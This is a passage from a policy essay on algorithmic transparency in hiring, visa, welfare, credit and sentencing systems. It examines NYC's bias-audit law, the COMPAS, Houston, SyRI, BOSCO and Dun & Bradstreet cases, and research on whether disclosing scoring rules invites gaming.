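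Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The calculation rests on an extreme assumption, as they acknowledge. If the missing applicants had the same racial mix as the others, 20 of the 100 in the example would be Black, and the ratio would be about 0.82 even if the software rejected all 20. Assuming the same racial mix in the real audits, 28 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The audits therefore don't show whether the tools meet the four-fifths rule.

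Some audits followed the law and still revealed little about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data. When there is too little real data, auditors can use test data. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, which show little bias because they are random.

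The prescribed measure can also miss disparities in whom the employer selects. For software that scores applicants, the audit counts how many people in each group scored above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above it. The published impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are selected at a third of the men's rate, but the published ratio is still 1.

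Other omissions did break the rules. The law requires employers to publish the date they first used the software, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find it in 86 per cent of the audits. They also saw employers post a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results for anyone who had not saved a copy.

Vendors and the press nevertheless treated the audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". When the law took effect, news reports said that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, which the law has never required. This partly supports the argument that disclosure creates false beliefs, although the belief here was about fairness, not human control. The belief also didn't last, at least in the press, where later articles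 said that the law had largely failed and that everyone ignored it.

### How the city enforced the law

The city relied on complaints to find violations, but an applicant who never gets a notice has no reason to suspect that software assessed her. The department received only two complaints in the law's first two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), a local news report. People who did try to complain may not have got through, since 75 per cent of state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department.

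Those auditors worked for the New York State Comptroller, who called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that city staff found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, where the state auditors found at least 17 potential ones. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

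In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's commissioner told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first". Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study that June.

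The department has changed considerably in 2026. It accepted most of the state auditors' recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their software. The new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In May he told the council that the department could employ 561 people, the most in its history, but had 409. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) lists cases against delivery apps, restaurant franchises and employment agencies, but describes none of them as a case under the hiring law.

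Algorithmic decision-making has since become one of the department's priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If the department can use that power under the hiring law, it could find out whether an employer with no posted audit uses covered software, which the students couldn't determine. But Wright and colleagues read the law itself as giving the department no power to investigate proactively.

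Employers' duties remain the same. A bill described in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) would create an office of AI oversight inside the department, with its own complaints portal, but would not change the audit rules. A separate law, the New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), only orders research into how such tools affect city employees.

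### Employers that stopped using the software

One company told Consumer Reports that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. The duty to publish was enough to change the company's behaviour, without any applicant reading an audit.

It is unclear whether applicants gained from this. The company's tools may have been biased, or the company may just have wanted to avoid the cost of an audit. Human recruiters presumably now screen its New York applicants, and no law requires employers to publish bias audits of human recruiters. If the tools had selected women at 90 per cent of the men's rate and the recruiters select them at 75 per cent, women are worse off, and nobody will publish the figure. A disclosure rule that applies to software but not to people can push employers towards human recruiters, whose decisions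 they don't have to measure.

### Canada's visa assessments

Canadian federal agencies must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated decision system. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels require stricter safeguards, so the published assessment can affect how an agency runs its system even if no member of the public reads it.

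Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the published assessment of a visa system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The system sorts temporary visa applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Only officers can refuse an application, and the immigration department withholds the sorting rules and the system's analysis from them to avoid influencing their decisions.

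The system is also unusually easy to explain because it uses a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow. Government scientists who reviewed it suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

Little of that explanation reached applicants. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk ask for a long written answer. The document says little about which facts the system uses, how it defines complexity or how sorting affects the outcome. It mentions bias tests and records of officers' decisions to override the system, but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public. It rates the system at level two, for moderate and reversible effects, yet describes the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

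Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five forums on Canadian immigration and closely analysed the roughly 5 per cent specifically about temporary visas. One post described a traveller who needed a visa for a four-hour stopover on the way to Japan. He had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for his time in Canada, and an officer refused him partly because his finances were insufficient. The poster asked, "Is this not enough?" Other users compared waiting times and tried to work out when their own answers would come. One said the wait had risen from about 210 days to more than 390.

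Das and colleagues use such posts to identify three mismatches between the official account and applicants' experience. Applicants have to guess the criteria from other people's cases. The rules are formally the same for everyone, but applicants believe their nationality and travel history affect how they are treated. And the assessment gives little weight to waiting, although a long delay can mean a parent misses a grandchild's birth.

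The study is weaker evidence about disclosure than it first appears. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and the posts don't show whether anyone had read the assessment and found it useless or had never heard of it. The stopover traveller also complained about an officer's decision, which a document about sorting software would not explain. The delays are more relevant, because the software mainly directs applications through the process and the assessment doesn't explain how this affects processing times.

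Das and colleagues did read the assessment critically. They noticed the tension between "moderate" and "little to no impact" because the government had published both.

### Britain's algorithmic transparency records

The British government launched a similar scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in 2021. Each record describes what a tool does, why a public body uses it and how staff use its output. In February 2024 the government said it would make the standard compulsory for central departments. The requirement is government policy and not a statute, so an applicant can't go to court simply because a department has failed to publish a record.

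In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported that no department had registered a system since that announcement. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records by January 2025, up from nine when the *Guardian* published its article. The press and Parliament may have prompted some of this increase, though departments could already have been preparing the records. The count has the same flaw as the number of audits in New York, because nobody outside government knows how many systems should have a record.

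### Whether transparency failed or was never tried

Critics can cite Local Law 144 as proof that publication doesn't work. Defenders can answer that the law drew two complaints and no known penalties in its first two years, so it was close to voluntary and is weak evidence about compulsory publication. Both are partly right, because better enforcement would fix some of the law's problems but not others.

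| Problem in New York | Would better enforcement fix it? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employers post no audit | Yes, if inspectors can see how employers use the software | Nothing |
| Audits omit the date of first use | Yes | Nothing |
| Employers give the score just too little weight for the law to apply | No | A broader definition of covered software |
| Applicants don't state their race or sex | No | Estimates, or a limit on how much data can be missing |
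| Pooled data hide an employer's own results | No | Separate figures for each employer |
| A low impact ratio has no consequence | No | A minimum ratio, or a duty to justify a low one |

The defenders' answer is strongest on the first step, because so few audits appeared that applicants, journalists and rival employers hardly had a chance to respond. We can't tell from the evidence how they would have. The defenders' answer is weaker on the content of the audits, because an employer could have obeyed every rule and still posted an audit that contained none of its own data.

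The Canadian case also suggests that enforcement is only part of the problem. The immigration department published its assessment but left out how sorting affects processing times. A fine would not have fixed this, because the questionnaire did not ask for that information. Its designers would have had to ask applicants beforehand what they needed to know.

A fairer test of publication would start with a list of who has to publish. New York could require every employer above a certain size to tell the city whether it uses hiring software and, if it thinks the law doesn't apply, to explain why. Among the 267 sampled employers with jobs in the city, this rule would have produced 14 audits and 253 signed statements. Inspectors could then have checked a random 25 of the statements, giving the city its first estimate of how many employers were breaking the law.

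Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers also send each audit to the enforcing agency, which would post them all on one public website in a standard format. Researchers would no longer need hundreds of hours to find the audits, and employers could not quietly replace a bad result. If employers then published ratios of 0.6 and kept the software anyway, researchers could fairly conclude that publication alone does not change employers' behaviour.

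## Cases in which secrecy was broken

Outsiders have sometimes learned more about a system by requesting its records or suing its operator than they would have from any general duty to publish. Six cases come up often in the debate. In two of them, in Houston and The Hague, the system's workings stayed secret throughout, and the operator lost because of that secrecy.

### Outcomes without the code

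COMPAS, a secret model for predicting reoffending, gives defendants scores from 1 to 10. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. Just before publication, the developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), told the reporters that its calculation included factors such as education and employment, but it would not give them the calculation itself.

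ProPublica tested COMPAS risk scores without access to the formula behind them. The reporters chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws, and the sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records, to see who was arrested again within two years. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4 per cent of the matches were wrong.

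The table shows the results for the Black and white defendants whom ProPublica could follow for two years, with medium and high scores combined as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not arrested again, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Arrested again, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Arrested again, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
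| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 48% |
| **Share of "higher risk" defendants arrested again** | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated white defendants as low risk far more often than Black defendants.

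Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objected that these error rates ignore how often each group reoffends. The company preferred a test called predictive parity, under which defendants rated higher risk should reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS nearly met this test. Among the defendants it rated higher risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were arrested again.

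Both sides could be right about the figures, because the two tests conflict when groups have different rearrest rates. Suppose police rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in another. In each group, a model flags 60 per cent of the people who are later rearrested, and 60 per cent of the people it flags are rearrested, so it treats the groups identically by the company's test. In the first group it flags 50 people, 30 of them correctly. The other 20 are false positives among the 50 people who were not rearrested, a rate of 40 per cent. In the second group it flags 40 people, 24 of them correctly. The other 16 are false positives among the 60 people who were not rearrested, a rate of 27 per cent, so the model treats the groups very differently by ProPublica's test.

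In the Broward data, the rearrest rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. Nobody could have settled the dispute by reading the code, because the disagreement was about which errors matter and what an arrest measures. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap comes from policing, and the company's defence is weaker.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that *Machine Bias* had applied its two-year limit incorrectly and kept too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake affected the figures for predictive parity but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. It could be found only because ProPublica had released its data, whereas Northpointe has not released its formula.

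### A warning to judges

Seven weeks after ProPublica published its analysis, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) whether judges could use COMPAS in sentencing. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis got six years in prison and five under supervision.

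Loomis argued that the secrecy of COMPAS violated his constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as how often the police had arrested him, and could offer other evidence that the score was wrong. That would help if an official had typed 12 arrests instead of two, but not if COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. The state believed that it compared men with men and women with women, while Loomis said nobody outside the company knew.

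The court allowed judges to consider the score as long as it does not decide the sentence and they explain what other factors support it. Every report to a judge that contains a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings:

- the developer has refused to reveal how it weighs the factors
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals
- some studies have raised the question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk
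- nobody has yet checked its accuracy on people in Wisconsin
- its designers did not intend it for sentencing

The court cited ProPublica's analysis as one reason for its concern about race, so the disclosure in Florida helped to produce one of the warnings. But a judge who reads that warning still can't tell whether a Black defendant's score of 8 should be a 6. Loomis did not benefit from the warning, because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the court upheld it.

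Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the subject, but the court turned it down.

### Secrecy that counted against the operator

Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly on how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated these "value-added" scores and kept its code secret from both the teachers and the district. In 2012 the district made a low score a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union sued in 2014. Education Week (2017) reported the union's argument that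 the scores disadvantaged some groups, including teachers of English-language learners and teachers of high achievers.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the claim that the secrecy of the scoring method denied teachers due process. Federal precedent covering Texas requires a public employer to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Houston's teachers could not recalculate their scores, and neither could their expert witness, who had seen far more of the code than teachers could. Each score also depended on other teachers' pupils, so an error in one teacher's data could change every other teacher's score. The district had told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole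 analysis.

The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, so the men could not have them retested, and a general account of the laboratory's methods was not enough to make the dismissals fair.

The district said it could not force SAS to give up its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but said the remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The teachers never got the code, but in the settlement that followed, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, adds that the district paid $237,000 in legal costs. Houston had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, and the local union's president said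 no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

The same judge who sided with the teachers on the system's secrecy rejected their union's claim that the scores were too biased and erratic to be a rational way to assess teachers. The constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores had some connection with good teaching.

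Disclosures from the district's own files did help the teachers. The district argued that a score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could ignore. But its staff documents set targets for "exiting" low scorers, and its letters to several teachers gave low value-added scores as a reason for dismissal, so the judge did not believe the district's claim. The Wisconsin court, by contrast, accepted that the trial judge had given COMPAS little or no weight. That difference does much to explain why the two courts reached opposite results under the same constitutional guarantee. Loomis could also check the facts about himself, whereas a teacher's score rested on other people's records. But by the Texas judge's reasoning, Loomis had a fair complaint too, because he knew COMPAS's general method but could not test its result.

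The Dutch government went further than SAS and kept the model behind SyRI, its fraud-detection system, from the judges as well. SyRI combined records from tax offices, benefit agencies and other public bodies, and produced a "risk report" on people who might be committing fraud. The Hague District Court (2020) heard a challenge from several civil society groups. The government refused to reveal the model or its indicators because, it argued, people would then adjust their behaviour. It described the model as a simple decision tree that gave points for each warning sign and flagged people above a threshold, but the court said it could not check this.

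The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that they did not cover. A report could stay on the register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person concerned. The government had used SyRI only in districts that it regarded as problem areas. The court saw a risk that the model would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background, but it could not determine whether this had happened because it had not seen the model.

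This ignorance hurt the government because Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state interfere with private life only where this is necessary and proportionate. The court accepted that welfare fraud was serious enough to justify some interference, but without any insight into the model it could not conclude that the law contained sufficient safeguards. The Hague District Court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, records that the legislation has no binding effect. In Wisconsin, the lack of knowledge had instead hurt Loomis, who had to prove that the judge had relied on his sex and failed to do so.

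Public disclosure might not have been the only way to save SyRI. The court objected to the lack of insight into the system, "or at least" to the lack of other safeguards to make up for it, and criticised the absence of independent review before each project. An outside inspector with full access to the model might have answered part of the court's objection while the indicators stayed secret.

### Reasons for one customer

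In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract that cost 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain how it had rated her. The agency said that it had given her personal details equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was not enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had complied, although it had sent nothing new since the ruling.

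The case reached the EU's highest court, where *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) held that a formula is not an explanation. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data, and it can't refuse because they are too complicated. If the score behind the refusal differed from the one it sent her, it must also explain the difference. To let CK check the agency's account, an expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted her to receive the formula, the value given to each fact about her, and a list of other people's scores from the months before and after hers. The CJEU did not give her a right to all of this.

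Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance for every case. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. CK might still receive only a short explanation, but somebody other than the agency could compare it with the real calculation. That check matters more than clearer wording in a case where a good score had somehow led to a refusal.

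The ruling came more than five years after CK won in Austria. Within two weeks, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the Austrian data protection authority, wrote to the credit agencies' trade body about the ruling. An Austrian court later applied it to an agency that denied making automated decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a trade news report, says the court rejected this defence because other companies relied substantially on the agency's scores.

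Two rulings of 11 June 2026 have since set limits. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's supreme administrative court, held that people can demand the logic behind a score only if an automated decision has actually affected them significantly. A woman who wants to know why her score is low may therefore have to apply for a mortgage and be refused before she can demand an explanation. In the other case, reported in PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, a man wanted the general economic statistics that an agency had used in his score. The court held that these are not in themselves personal data and overturned an order to disclose them.

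### Code for the public

Spain's Supreme Court has gone furthest on source code. The Spanish government subsidises electricity for poorer and otherwise vulnerable households, an estimated 5 million when the scheme began in 2009. According to the free-software campaign group FSFE (2026), a 2016 court ruling led the government to tighten the rules, and existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018. A program called BOSCO then checked whether they qualified.

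Civio (2025), a Spanish organisation that investigates public bodies, recounts that it first asked for BOSCO's code in 2018 and lost repeatedly in the following years. The government withheld the code on grounds of public security and intellectual property. During that time, Civio obtained technical documents and test results and used them to report that BOSCO turned down some people who were entitled to the discount.

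In September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) ordered the government to provide a program's source code. The court applied Spain's freedom of information law, which requires an authority that wants to keep something secret to weigh the harm of disclosure against the public's interest in knowing. It reasoned that when a program decides on social rights, people sometimes need the source code to check that it follows the law.

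BOSCO suits this reasoning unusually well because it applies rules that the government has published. Suppose the law gives a discount to households with an income of up to 12,000 euros, and a programmer has written "less than 12,000". A reader of the code could find the mistake in one line, but someone with only the results might never notice it, since few households earn exactly 12,000 euros. COMPAS has no such legal text, so if a reader learned that it gave previous arrests a weight of 0.3, they would have nothing to compare the number with.

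Spanish lawyers disagree about how much the judgment adds. In *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, Tahirí Moreno (2025) considers the weighing of interests nothing new and argues that the court misjudged a basic fact about access to the code. Quintana (2026), the judge who wrote the judgment, discusses access to code alongside the separate requirement that public authorities give reasons for automated decisions. The judgment did not restore anybody's subsidy. If Civio finds a mistake, somebody will still have to get the program corrected and the old refusals reopened.

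### A model developed in the open

Amsterdam tried to avoid the faults that had ended SyRI. Its Smart Check model flagged welfare applications for further investigation using 15 facts about each applicant, and staff could see how much each fact contributed. The city tested the model for bias, consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, and let journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* examine it in detail. The journalists published their account in 2025.

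In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers reduced the gap by changing how much weight the training data gave to different people. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants and women more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. The city dropped it that November.

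The city stopped because it had measured the model's effects on real applicants and compared the results with those of its own staff. No court forced it to stop, and no campaigner had to extract the figures. The city could have run the same trial in private and reached the same decision, but openness made a bad result harder to ignore. It also let the recipients' council argue that the city shouldn't use such a model even if it worked. SyRI may have produced equally bad results, but nobody outside the government could have known.

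### Which information made the difference

| Case | What came out, and to whom | What forced it out | Legal test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Scores and later arrests, to reporters and then the public | Florida's open-records law | Due process, in Loomis's appeal | Wisconsin judges may use it, with warnings |
| Houston | Staff policies and letters, to the union; part of the code, to its expert | The lawsuit | Due process | No dismissals over scores that teachers can't test |
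| SyRI | A general description, to the court | Nothing; the model stayed secret | Respect for private life | The law lost its force |
| Dun & Bradstreet | An explanation owed to the customer; disputed secrets to a court or authority | EU data protection law | The right to meaningful information | Agencies must explain the method they really used |
| BOSCO | An order to give the source code to Civio | Freedom of information law | Secrecy weighed against public interest | Outsiders can check the code against the law |
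| Amsterdam | Design, code and trial results, to the city's advisers and the press | Nothing; the city chose to | None | The city dropped the model |

Nobody won any of these cases by finding a fault in the source code, though BOSCO may yet provide an example. In Houston, the expert had partial access to the code and still could not verify the teachers' scores. That access was useful mainly because the failure showed the judge that a teacher would have no chance of verifying them.

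Data on outcomes did the most to reveal how a system treated different groups. Without Broward County's records, ProPublica could not have calculated error rates, and reasons given to each defendant would not have revealed the gap between groups. Yet the figures alone did little to change how the law treated COMPAS, because no rule limited that gap. In Wisconsin, judges received only a written warning. If a statute had barred one group's false positive rate from exceeding another's by more than a quarter, Broward County's rates of 45 and 23 per cent would have violated it, and the county would have had to change the model or stop using it.

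Houston and SyRI suggest that a strong right can also defeat a system that nobody has managed to open, provided that the operator has to justify itself. The law can then reach its result without disclosure, but it still gives operators a reason to disclose next time. An operator may prefer to abandon the system instead, as Houston did. That protects people from decisions they can't check, but it doesn't show whether the old decisions were wrong.

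These six cases can't show how often disclosure works, because people remember them for having had an effect. Suppose journalists and campaigners make 200 requests for records about such systems. Authorities refuse 150 of them. Of the 50 they grant, 45 reveal nothing remarkable and five lead to a scandal or a court ruling. Anyone who studies only those five will conclude that disclosure nearly always matters, even though only one request in 40 had an effect. Loomis's appeal is an exception, because it is famous even though he lost.

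The parties to these cases were also untypical. A union with more than 6,100 members backed the Houston teachers, and established organisations brought the Dutch and Spanish cases. Five of the six systems served public authorities, which are subject to open-records laws and constitutional duties that seldom bind a private lender. A borrower who suspects that her bank's model is unfair cannot request the scores of 18,000 other customers. In Europe she can go to court, as CK did for years over a contract worth 10 euros a month, but she can win only an explanation of her own refusal.

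## What secrecy protects, and who should see what

A bank can argue against showing borrowers its credit model because they might game it, competitors might copy it, and the data behind it might expose other customers' finances. Each of these reasons can be sound, but a bank could also use any of them to hide a poor model.

### How people game a credit score

Gaming means changing one's behaviour to satisfy a known rule without having the quality that the decision-maker wants to measure. Many credit scores are higher for people who use a small share of their available credit. A woman who owes £2,000 on a card with a £4,000 limit is using 50 per cent. If she opens a second card with the same limit and doesn't use it, the share falls to 25 per cent, but she still owes £2,000 and is no more likely to repay it.

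Some responses to a known rule are harmless or useful. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, distinguish gaming from correcting a mistake and from becoming better qualified. If applicants learn that a lender counts length of employment, one who invents an earlier start date makes the lender's decisions worse, but one who corrects a wrong date or stays in her job for another year does not.

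Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command, argues in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) that it is risky to tell decision subjects how a system decides when three conditions hold:

- they have strong incentives to adapt to the system
- they have the technical ability to work out how the inputs affect decisions
- there is a gap between what the system measures and the outcome its operator wants

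In such cases Talbert would give the details to regulators instead. Decision subjects would still learn that the deployer used an algorithm and which general categories of information it considered, and they would have some way to seek redress. Talbert accepts that they would find it harder to challenge decisions.

The main examples are credit scores and search rankings, which industries help people raise even though the scoring company FICO and Google keep their exact formulas secret. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, reported that a quick Google search suggested more than 50,000 websites with the phrase "hack your credit score". These examples show that people can game a rule they have only partly worked out, but not how much more they would game it if they could read it. The first two conditions also hold for many loans and jobs, since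 applicants badly want to be accepted and can pay for advice. Much therefore depends on the gap between the measure and the outcome.

### When a known rule is hard to game

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Cofone and Strandburg argued that people can game decision-making algorithms only in a narrow range of situations. Their 2026 article lists four requirements for gaming. The rule must track the desired quality loosely enough to leave room for gaming. The disclosure must concern facts that people can change, which excludes age and past convictions. The change must be worth the effort and expense. It must also improve the person's result without making the person more suitable.

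Cofone and Strandburg illustrate this with a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it requires five years of volunteering for ten hours a week, it can safely publish the rule, because hardly anyone would do 2,600 hours of unpaid work just to look devoted. If it requires only a single ten-hour stint, publishing the rule would encourage people to game it, but the rule would be a poor test of devotion even if kept secret.

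There are exceptions. If only gang members use a certain hideout, the police can identify them accurately by watching the door, but the gang will move once it finds out. Secrecy is most useful for signs like this, which are accurate only by coincidence and easy to change. Some signs of fraud may be similar. Cofone and Strandburg also accept that a secret, gameable rule is sometimes the best available, because a rule that is both accurate and hard to game would cost too much.

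### What people did when they knew the rule

Björkegren and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to score borrowers. They built an app that recorded how participants used their phones, and offered them up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. When participants learned how the model worked, the predictive performance of ordinary models fell by 23 per cent on average.

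The researchers also built models that anticipated this. They first paid people to change particular habits, to find out which were easy to change. Outgoing messages, for instance, were easier to change than incoming ones. The new models allowed for these differences, and disclosure reduced their performance by only about 8 per cent. Phone habits are much easier to change than a repayment history, so a conventional credit model might lose less. But people would probably try harder to get a mortgage than to win 1,000 shillings.

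Gaming can also do less harm than the behaviour it replaces. Italy's tax agency used to tell small firms how much revenue its model expected them to declare, and exempted those that declared at least that much from one kind of audit. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) examined more than 26 million filings and found that many firms declared almost exactly that amount. From 2011, a reform gave compliant firms more protection and promised closer attention to the rest. Firms above the threshold then became less honest relative to others, while those below it became more honest. Average reported profits still rose by 16.2 per cent over six years in the sectors covered by the reform.

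Suppose two shops each earn 130,000 euros, and the agency expects 100,000 from both. Before the reform, one declared 80,000 and the other declared all 130,000. Now both declare 100,000. Both are gaming the rule, but total declared income still rises if there are at least two shops of the first kind for every one of the second. However, firms knew the threshold both before and after the reform, so Di Gregorio and colleagues had to rely on a theoretical model to conclude that a disclosed rule works better than a secret one.

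### Models in which openness improves decisions

Some theorists find that disclosure can help the decision-maker even when everyone responds strategically. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, model an employer that wants to hire talented people but can't observe talent directly, so it relies on two clues. One is education, which makes people more productive and is easier for talented people to acquire. The other is only correlated with talent, and anyone who knew about it could fake it with almost no effort. For example, good programmers might tend to use a particular web browser.

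While the rule is secret, the browser helps talented applicants stand out, so they have less reason to study. Once the employer publishes the rule, everyone installs the browser. It no longer indicates talent, so talented applicants have to study to stand out. If studying is much easier for them than for others, only they study, and the employer can tell the two groups apart. If it is about equally hard for both groups, both may study. The employer then can't tell them apart, but it may still gain because recruits who have studied are more productive.

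This improvement generally makes applicants worse off, and in most cases where the employer in the model prefers openness, the applicants would prefer secrecy. The result also depends on the employer having a measure, like education, that is costly to acquire and useful in the job. A lender that scored people only on their choice of browser would lose its only clue by disclosing this, and would have nothing to replace it.

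*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that expects gaming and raises its cut-off to compensate. Suppose people with a true score of 600 or more would repay and others would not, and anyone can easily add up to 20 points by gaming the system. The lender therefore requires 620. If applicants know this, everyone with a true score of at least 600 can reach the cut-off and nobody else can, so the lender makes no mistakes.

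If the cut-off is secret, applicants have to guess it from other people's results. A woman with 605 points who guesses 610 adds five points and falls short. If she guesses 630, she decides she can't reach it and doesn't try. Either way, the lender refuses someone who would have repaid.

Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the "price of opacity". They estimated it by simulating how applicants would behave, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending website. The lender lost about 9 percentage points of accuracy when each applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions, and about 4 when each had seen 4,096. Secrecy therefore did the most harm to people with few contacts to learn from. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her true details, but she changed them because the lender had refused nearly everyone she knew, and it then refused her.

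These figures depend on simulated changes by applicants and on "correct" decisions taken from Prosper's own risk grades, not from actual repayments. In some artificial data, secrecy helped the lender. The open rule was only about as accurate as an ordinary model when nobody changed anything. Ghalme and colleagues therefore show that openness need not reduce accuracy, but not that it beats a secret rule that nobody tries to guess.

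In *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016) assume the opposite, that users can behave strategically only if the algorithm is transparent. In their model, transparency leaves the designer worse off. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether secrecy stops people from guessing how an algorithm works. It clearly hasn't with credit scores, but it might with a new system that few people have encountered.

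A decision-maker could also make its rule harder to game by choosing it partly at random. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that the decision-maker can then do better by revealing its random choices than by hiding them, because its interests partly overlap with those of applicants. For example, a lender and a good borrower both gain if the borrower knows how to show that she will repay.

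### Trade secrets and privacy

The usual argument for trade secrets is that a company won't pay to develop a better model if competitors can copy it immediately. Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument for some commercial products but think it is weak for many decision systems. A public agency that builds its own software has no competitors, and one that commissions software can pay the developer for the work through the contract.

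Competitors can normally learn a trade secret by taking the product apart, or invent the same thing independently. Both are very hard with a credit model, since each applicant sees only her own result and the lender holds the repayment records. The secret may last much longer than the lender needs to recover its development costs, which may have been low if it already had the records. Secrecy can even discourage developers from building better models, because a better model earns them little if nobody can tell it is better.

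An organisation can also protect a trade secret while showing it to some outsiders. In the EU, a company that claims trade secrecy must already show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority.

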